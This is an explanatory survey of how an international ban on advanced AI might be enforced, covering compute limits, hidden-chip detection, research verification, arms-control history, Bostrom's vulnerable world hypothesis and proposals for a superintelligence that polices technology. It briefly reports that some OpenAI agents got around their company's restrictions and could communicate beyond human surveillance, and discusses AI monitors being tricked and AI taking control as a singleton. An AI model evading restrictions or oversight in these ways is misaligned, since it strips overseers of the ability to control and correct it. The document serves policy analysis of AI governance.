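These calculations all assume that training methods would keep improving during a ban at the rate they improve now. Much of the research behind those improvements happens at companies that run experiments on huge computing clusters, which a ban would take away. If new methods depend on large experiments, a limit on compute would also slow the progress that makes the limit less effective.

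Peter Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations suggests that many do not need much computing power. He estimated the computing capacity used to develop each one and found that about half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, half the number the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A quarter took a negligible amount of computation, although some still had to be tested on many chips at once. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine, and sixteen H100s could repeat them all in about 42 minutes.

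The count probably understates the computation researchers needed. It covers only the experiments in the final papers, leaving out failed attempts and later work that showed the ideas still helped in larger models. Secret innovations at the leading companies may also have taken more computation. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The computation behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap would restrict research more than it would have in the past.

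Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They trained small models with older and newer designs and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most improvements saved about the same proportion at every model size, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Switching to the transformer from the LSTM, the design that preceded it, saved proportionally more at higher levels of performance. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023 gives a saving of about 350-fold.

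A better balance between model size and training data also saved more in larger runs. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For someone limited to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, a smaller gain than chips made in a decade. Much of the progress may therefore have come from applying a few ideas to ever larger runs rather than from steady invention. If so, stopping the growth in compute would stop much of the improvement.

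However, the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the study extrapolates to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any it included. He also notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily. Patel and Han found that, between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed to train their small models 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. A ban that covered only research into algorithms would miss progress from better data.

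The two sets of results are compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but its full value became clear only in large training runs. A small team working during a ban might find something equally important and have trouble recognising it. Scher cites industry researchers who say many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. So a limit on compute would make progress slower and less certain, but a team that tried enough ideas could still find an important one by luck.

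### Finding hidden chips

The draft treaty's enforcement begins with chips because they are physical objects that come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into preventing the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

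Monitoring known chips is demanding but feasible. Inspectors could live on site, watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that most of the more sophisticated methods needed years of development but thought physical access could often replace them. If nothing else worked, a government could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but people would then lose the use of existing models, which the treaty tries to preserve.

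Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved site. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. Most of these may belong to ordinary small businesses, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

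Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and need so much cooling. Satellites can pick out most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones are harder to tell apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if its owner concealed it. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

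Even so, it is uncomfortably high for the treaty. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, comparable to the largest training runs so far. A site with 1,000 would pass the treaty's upper limit in less than two weeks. Satellites could therefore miss a site large enough for a serious violation, so governments would also have to rely on sales records, supplier documents, inspections and informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining such sources, so that photographs or a supplier's records can give inspectors a reason to visit a particular building.

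A ban could become easier to enforce over time in one respect. If every new chip goes to an approved site, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors need to find it only once. But, as Peter Barnett points out, governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips before it starts. Some may also refuse to let foreigners into military data centres, and the number of chips outside the main AI powers is growing fast. Barnett recommends that governments start now by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking equipment in a few countries, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing time instead of owning hardware. These steps would be a small burden compared with a halt and would keep a halt possible.

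Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That seems plausible for private companies, which cannot easily hide 10,000 chips from their government and staff. The case is weaker for a major state willing to cheat. How long the treaty would stay sufficient depends on research, so it restricts research too.

### Restricting research as well as chips

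Scher's paper discusses how countries could check that researchers are obeying such restrictions, and describes three kinds of potential violator. A state might run a secret project with its own hidden data centres and excellent security. An established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, would have the skills to violate the rules but would generally obey the law. Academics or other small groups might continue the research for ideological reasons, though they would probably make slow progress unless they discovered a new approach.

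Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups. Five are not strictly forms of verification, since they prevent violations instead of detecting them.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations that could easily break the rules | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans, checks before publication | Only works on organisations that inspectors know about |
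| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what models are used for | Hidden chips escape it |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research, securing unpublished methods | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Many of these measures have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 and gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher suggests adding asylum for informants and their families. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects.

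Scher prefers automated checks for established companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of prohibited research, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code, and confidence that nobody had tricked the AI system. Examining every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods would also help. A secret team could still invent a method on a small hidden cluster, but it would expose itself if it used that method in the large declared data centres.

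Other measures are weaker. Scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Requiring several employees to certify that no banned research is under way would be cheap, but a competent conspiracy could easily evade it. Requiring approval of research plans would mostly catch people who had proposed prohibited work by accident. Scher also warns that governments could abuse many of these tools for political repression.

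#### How much the law itself would do

Most people and companies obey the law even when the police are unlikely to catch them. Investors would leave a prohibited field, universities would stop teaching it, and researchers would risk prison and disgrace. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

How much a fall in research effort would slow progress depends on how progress responds to effort. If effort fell to 10% and the rate of improvement fell in proportion, the hundredfold drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take 42 years, instead of 4.2 years at a threefold improvement a year. But the first researchers in a field often find the easiest and most valuable ideas, so progress may slow by less than effort falls. If the rate of improvement varied with the square root of effort, the drop would take only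 13 years. Starting from Epoch AI's tenfold rate, it would take 20 years under the first assumption and a little over six under the second.

These calculations support restricting research, since even the most pessimistic one gives the treaty several more years. But they do not guarantee the decades of safety that the treaty's designers may need. An average is also a poor guide to the most dangerous violator. A state that believed all its rivals had stopped might increase its own effort, because it could gain a lead that nobody else was trying to close.

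#### Two arms-control treaties

The history of arms control suggests that it matters whether a ban restricts equipment or research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it within Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

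START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, held much better. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged detailed data, told each other when they moved weapons, and let inspectors into missile bases. They argued over details, but both had met the limits by the end of 2001, and the treaty ran until its scheduled end in 2009. Peter Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can agree to intrusive inspections.

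Missiles are large, come from known factories and stay in service for decades. Chips share some of these features, but there are millions of them and one fits in a suitcase. Research on AI methods is more like the Soviet germ weapons programme, because the same laboratories and skills can serve legal and illegal purposes. That programme employed tens of thousands of people, about as many as Scher and colleagues think could help to advance frontier AI. They find it reassuring that the number is so small, and Peter Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. But the Soviet example shows that a closed society can keep that many people quiet for more than 15 years.

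The draft treaty would give inspectors powers that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, so the Soviet case is not a fair test of it. But governments may not use those powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, and according to Scher no country has ever done so. A government may hesitate to accuse another if it might be wrong or fears a similar demand in return. Delay would also matter more for AI. Pasechnik's evidence came too late to prevent the Soviet programme but early enough for governments to press Moscow to end it. A secret AI project might need only a few years, and if it built a misaligned superintelligence, an informant who came forward afterwards could not help.

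### When AI does the research

These restrictions rely on skilled people being scarce. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, and a government can watch the experts, interview them or offer them money to talk. Scher writes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project will need only the chips. An AI system does not defect to another country, and a developer can quickly make many copies of it. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

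Automated research would also undo the treaty's most useful compromise, which lets people keep running existing models. If a model could invent better training methods, using it would be a form of prohibited research. Inspectors would have to examine what people asked models to do, or restrict chips to approved models. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But users might disguise their requests, and no test can yet prove that a model is unable to do a particular kind of work. The closest precedent for chips that run only approved software is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

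The 16 chips are too few to train a frontier model quickly, but they may be enough to run one. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the weights of the largest open models need. A cluster this small would run only a few copies of a model as automated researchers and could not test their ideas in large experiments, so its progress might be slow. Nobody knows how much the shortage of computing power would matter. Ho thinks automated researchers might find ways around it, but considers the evidence weak in both directions.

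Peter Barnett therefore argues that governments should act before a company trains a model that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, a rival could never be sure that its owner had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Open-weight models currently lag the leading models by four to seven months, so one with the same ability might follow within that time unless the law prevented its release. But governments would have no clear sign that the last safe moment had come. A government that waited for proof might have to monitor every small cluster in the world, including those in universities, offices and private homes.

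## The argument that dangerous inventions require surveillance

If a few computer chips in a private home could one day cause a catastrophe, a government would have to monitor private homes to enforce a ban on advanced AI. Other technologies could raise the same problem. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that some future invention may force people to choose between near-total surveillance and devastation.

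Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

The worry predates the metaphor. LessWrong's reference article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces it to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or would inevitably destroy itself, and his remedy was to abolish war. Abolishing war might be enough if only states had the bomb, but Bostrom asks what would happen if anyone could make one.

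### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Making a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines a world in which it required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

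Szilard would first try to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics, universities would close their physics departments, and the students they turned away would speculate about the reason until some worked it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

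Governments could then try to remove the ingredients. Civilisation needs metal, but the police could confiscate glass and batteries, and most people would probably support this once bombs had destroyed a few cities. Some people would still hide these materials, so the authorities would rely on paid informants, frequent raids on homes and harsh punishments, perhaps including execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger returns when the survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

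### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when over 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
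2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent would be about 1.2 billion people today, and is more than twice the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a danger is bad enough to outweigh the objections to extreme countermeasures. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance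 would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear power that can strike first without fear of retaliation |
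| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people who use it in good faith cause a disaster | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

Whether a technology creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team in the world would have to succeed.

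Advanced AI could fit several of these types. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in type 2a, because fear of losing the lead may push a developer to launch an unsafe system. If all developers cooperated and launched a superintelligence they wrongly believed was safe, the disaster would be type 0. AI that could help any cult design a deadly virus would create a type 1 vulnerability, as would a method for building superintelligence at home.

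The remedy depends on the type of danger. A race between a few companies and states calls for an agreement between governments, because watching ordinary citizens does little to stop it.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

A vulnerable world could still survive if people restricted technology, changed what potential attackers want, policed individuals far more effectively, or created effective global governance. Bostrom thinks only the last two offer general protection.

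Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective research, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he suggests slowing work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear weapons cheaper. A ban on superintelligence would be a limited restriction of this kind, so his argument does not rule it out. But delay helps only temporarily if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon.

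Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. Suppose a new weapon is as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million and so on, up to all 8.2 billion. From a million to 8.2 billion is about 3.9 factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers halves the total harm, which is a change of 0.3 factors of ten. It would therefore prevent devastation in only about

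0.3 / 3.9 ≈ 8%

of cases. Bostrom's own rough estimate is 5 to 10%.

More specific measures also leave gaps. Censorship cannot stop someone from rediscovering an idea, governments cannot restrict ingredients that are already everywhere, and the threat of prison does not deter people who are willing to die.

Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would need to reliably stop its citizens from doing so. A country that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would endanger everyone else, so a global authority would need the power to make it do so. Bostrom thinks that with both in place, the world could survive most black balls and safely go on inventing.

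### The freedom tag

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else governments could use such a system.

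He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For today's population the bill would be

8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.15 trillion a year.

At that price, surveillance might even save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. Bostrom does not forecast when the cost will fall that far, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI is already greatly reducing the money and labour that mass surveillance requires.

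There is also an argument for building such a system before anyone needs it and leaving it mostly switched off. A laboratory might publish a discovery one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to respond, but a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom admits that a system built in advance would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

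He does not recommend the system outright. He calls it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is a reason for much stronger policing and global governance, and the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against, and he writes very little about those. Many readers have taken the paper as advocacy anyway, partly because it opens by advising policymakers that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

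### How many people want mass destruction

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction regardless of punishment. That would be over 8,200 people, more than ten times the number of cities with over a million inhabitants. He cites no data for this rate, and it could be far too high. If it were one in a billion, there would be about eight such people. Losing eight cities would be horrific but would kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people, so a world with easy nukes might survive without freedom tags. With a germ that killed billions after one release, any one of the eight could exceed that toll. The size of the apocalyptic residual therefore matters a great deal for bombs but very little for the worst pathogens.

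People who want mass destruction may also be bad at causing it. Aum Shinrikyo killed only dozens, despite its many recruits and weapons programmes. Other violent groups want to gain something, so governments can sometimes bargain with them.

Better technology could make up for incompetence. *The case for tyranny* (Huemer, 2020) gives a similar argument for an intrusive state, which Huemer considers one of the few strong objections to his own libertarianism. In his view, almost any technology that can do something great can also do something horrible. For example, an airliner needs a lot of energy to fly, and terrorists used that energy to attack buildings on 11 September 2001.

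In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing a rising trend in the damage that small groups could do with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. Esvelt's group has since retrained an open-weight model to help people seeking pandemic agents, which shows that expert help has become easier to get, but not that small groups are killing more people. But a weapon that kills billions the first time someone uses it would not show up in past trends.

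### Whether people can foresee dangerous inventions

In the simple urn model, nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that real technologies develop from earlier ones. He proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others and identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. A good map might let governments avoid particular black balls without watching everybody. Ćirković notes that H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel that later inspired Szilard.

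But Wells's novel did not tell anyone how to build a bomb, and Rutherford, who knew far more physics, was wrong about nuclear energy just before Szilard had his idea. Experts can even misjudge a device they are about to test. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A detailed map of dangerous technologies would also help terrorists find them.

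Even if governments knew which inventions were dangerous, they might fail to stop them. Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that restrictions often stop the wrong people. If governments banned laser enrichment, companies that wanted fuel for power stations would obey, while states that wanted weapons might continue. Many people have already identified superintelligence as a possible black ball, but governments have not agreed to prevent its development.

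### Whether defences catch up

Tabarrok thinks faster progress would make the world safer. He argues that most dangerous inventions have antidotes. For example, vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from engineered germs. The more people invent at once, the better the chance that an antidote arrives before the weapon or soon after it.

One reader replied that inventing a defence does not put it in place, and that a defence may have to work everywhere, all the time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Tabarrok answered that relative cost is what matters, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. That comparison makes defence look easier than it is, because a contagious virus keeps spreading at no further cost to the attacker.

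The safe record so far is less reassuring than it looks. Tabarrok estimates that people have made somewhere between 220 million and a billion inventions without a catastrophe. At a billion, such a record is more likely than not only if each batch of 100,000 inventions carries a risk below about 0.007%. But he projects that in 200 years people might make 3 billion inventions in a single year. At the highest risk that the record allows, the chance of surviving that year would be

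(1 − 0.00007)^30,000 ≈ 12%.

The real risk could be far lower, or zero. As Tabarrok accepts, the record cannot tell us which.

Part of the disagreement comes from Bostrom's definition of a type 1 vulnerability, which covers only technologies that make devastation extremely likely by default. Another reader pointed out that the germ would not create such a vulnerability if masks or vaccines worked well enough. Tabarrok replied that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition has excluded the alternatives. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the need for surveillance as a discovery about the real world. Nobody knows how many real technologies fit the definition, which is the more important question.

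Adding defences quickly could also create new problems. Manheim (2020) suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity makes a civilisation fragile, perhaps inevitably. If he is right, even protective technologies could add new ways to fail, and surveillance of criminals would not prevent unintended failures.

### Whether surveillance creates a greater danger

A surveillance system that can stop every terrorist can also stop every rebel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that could lead to lock-in, but adds that surveillance could help to catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup.

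Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, so even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes should worry about it. The state would have to stay in power to police technology, which would give it reason to crush dissent, block inventions that might create rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for its own use. A reader replied that the world might need intense surveillance only during an unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that temporary surveillance requires a reliable way to take the powers back, which Bostrom does not provide.

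Ćirković fears that surveillance could increase the number of people who want destruction. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. If oppressive policing radicalises people, governments may respond with more policing. He proposes resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising potential attackers. But by the calculation above, doubling or halving the number of potential attackers would change the outcome in only about 8% of cases, so both the effect and his remedy may matter less than he thinks.

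Other critics ask whose interests the system would serve. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a global security elite could pursue the interests of powerful states in the name of humanity. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that remedies for existential threats do more harm than good.

Bostrom anticipates some of these objections, arguing that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would rush into after an attack. He adds that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Suppose the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and worldwide surveillance would prevent devastation in three-quarters of the cases where it is. Surveillance would then remove 15 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it added less than that to the risk of an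 equally bad tyranny. These numbers are invented, and the two outcomes may not be equally bad. People could eventually recover from a disaster that killed 15% of them, but a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end.

### From human watchers to machine watchers

The benefits also depend on the system being almost perfect. If 8,200 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 82 would succeed. If each of them instead had a germ that could kill billions, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 820,000 to keep the chance of even one success below 1%.

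No human police force could do this. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and still could not watch everyone all the time. AI could. Suppose it monitored everybody and passed one minute in every 100,000 to a human officer. Each person would have a minute reviewed about every ten weeks. With eight-hour shifts, the world would need

(8.2 × 10⁹ × 1,440 minutes) / (100,000 × 480 minutes) ≈ 246,000

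officers on duty each day. They would see only what the AI chose to show them, so the system could be no more reliable than the AI.

The surveillance would also have to cover computers, not just people. Bostrom expects freedom tags to make encryption irrelevant, because their cameras would record whatever people typed or read on a screen. But AI agents can exchange messages without a keyboard or a screen. No one's tag would have recorded the OpenAI agents that got around the company's restrictions in July 2026.

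An AI watcher could also act faster than a human officer, who has to view a recording, perhaps question the wearer, and then send someone to the scene. The AI could compare the recording with purchases and laboratory records in seconds, then shut down a DNA synthesis machine before it finished. A human officer might be too slow to respond at all to an attack carried out by AI. But a system that acts this fast leaves people no time to correct a false alarm.

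Machine surveillance could protect privacy better than human surveillance does. Airport scanners let staff search only the bags that look suspicious. Cryptographers have developed a way for police to find the numbers of phones that were near several crime scenes without seeing the other numbers. Bostrom hopes for "structured transparency", in which the surveillance system runs only with the permission of several independent parties and each official receives only the information they need. An AI watcher could examine everything, report only preparations for mass destruction, and delete the rest. People would have to trust that it did so, and knowing they were being watched might still make them afraid to say or do anything unusual.

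Keeping people away from the recordings also leaves fewer people who could notice abuse or refuse to take part in it. If the AI decided for itself when to intervene, everyone's safety would depend on its aims and judgement. Some people propose giving a superintelligence that job.

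## The proposal that a superintelligence should police dangerous technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 that a superintelligence police dangerous technology, long before he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Supporters of the idea disagree about how intelligent the system should be, how long it should rule and whose values it should serve.

### The Sysop and humanity's considered wishes

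Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operators who run computer networks. A single superintelligence would act as an operating system for the solar system. People could do what they liked with their own property unless they tried to hurt someone. If someone tried to turn their property into a laser aimed at your house, the attempt would fail, much as a computer blocks an illegal operation.

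Yudkowsky expected a good superintelligence to choose this arrangement because he thought a world with many independent superintelligences would not last. He compared creating new ones to turning over cards in a deck. Most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would destroy everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. If each new system had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that the first 100 included none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the first 500, it would be under 1%. Perfect defences would not solve the problem, because a cruel ruler could torture people behind them and nobody could get in to help.

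At the time, Yudkowsky also opposed outlawing AI research. He warned that the most advanced project would then probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state. Mindplex raises a similar objection to the ban he now supports.

The Sysop also needed values, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed basing them on the wishes of everyone alive. In the paper's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The superintelligence would therefore work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who shared it, so a firm wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a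 weak and confused one held by 60%.

The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. This suits policing, since people who disagree about how to live could still agree that nobody should release a plague. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would choose a few background rules that anyone could learn, and would not want a machine to manage people's lives. But he refused to program this guess, or even a list of rights, into the system because he thought its programmers had no authority to decide such things for everyone else. They could cancel the project before the final launch, but could not keep adjusting it until they liked the result.

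He hoped the arrangement would be temporary and give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a good superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background and disappear once people no longer needed it.

### The singleton

A system that can stop every dangerous project has to be stronger than all its rivals. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls this kind of power a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and borders.

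A superintelligence could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. Even a moral code could be one if enough people followed it and enforced it on everyone else. Any singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might guarantee security so discreetly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad.

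The draft treaty's council would not be a singleton, because the United States or China could veto its decisions or leave. A policing superintelligence could not let a country opt out, at least for the most dangerous technologies.

### The AI nanny

Ben Goertzel wanted something less powerful than Yudkowsky's superintelligence and only temporary. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, compares it to a nanny who looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. It would have:

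- general intelligence about as far above that of humans as humans are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that makes it choose whichever action it calculates will best achieve them

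Its makers would program these goals in advance:

1. Avoid changing its own goals.
2. Avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly.
3. Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods such as food, water and housing.
5. Prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals.
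6. Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
7. Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel calls this "mildly superhuman", which seems an understatement, since apes could not supervise people. He also says he finds the idea odious in some respects, as he does government, but knows of no realistic alternative that is less so.

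The duty to hand over control is hard to reconcile with the duty to block threatening technologies. Somebody has to design the more intelligent successor, which is itself a technology that could threaten the nanny. The nanny would therefore have to permit research on a successor but stop anyone from switching one on too early.

Goertzel (2012) admits in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* that 200 years is an arbitrary figure. If nobody knew how to build a safe successor by then, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they learned how after only 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait the other 180, although a duty to hand over "within" 200 years seems to allow an earlier date. He also considers a nanny that would prevent dramatically superhuman AI forever.

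He thinks a long wait would do little harm, because the AI nanny would already have ended involuntary death. If so, the nanny would remove most of the harm that Bostrom's timing model attributes to delay, which a treaty cannot do.

### A narrow version and a vague one

The researcher Alexey Turchin objects that Goertzel's nanny is still a superintelligence, so its makers would face the control problem it was supposed to postpone. He proposes using narrow AI instead, which is better than people at particular tasks but has no general intelligence. A state would combine such systems for surveillance, code-breaking and military planning until it had a decisive advantage over its rivals. The state would then take over the world, watch every laboratory that might build dangerous AI, and either ban advanced AI research or let it advance slowly along a safe path.

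Turchin thinks an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower is most likely to build such a superintelligence, and names the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government as candidates. His model is British codebreaking in the Second World War. The codebreakers could read German messages, and could tell they were ahead because the Germans kept using the codes. He describes the plan as logical for a ruthless actor but does not recommend it, because a state that misjudged its advantage could start a world war.

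His plan also relied on narrow AI continuing to advance while general AI lagged behind. General-purpose models have since become the most advanced systems, and several companies in rival countries have strong ones, so one agency would struggle to gain a decisive lead with narrow systems alone.

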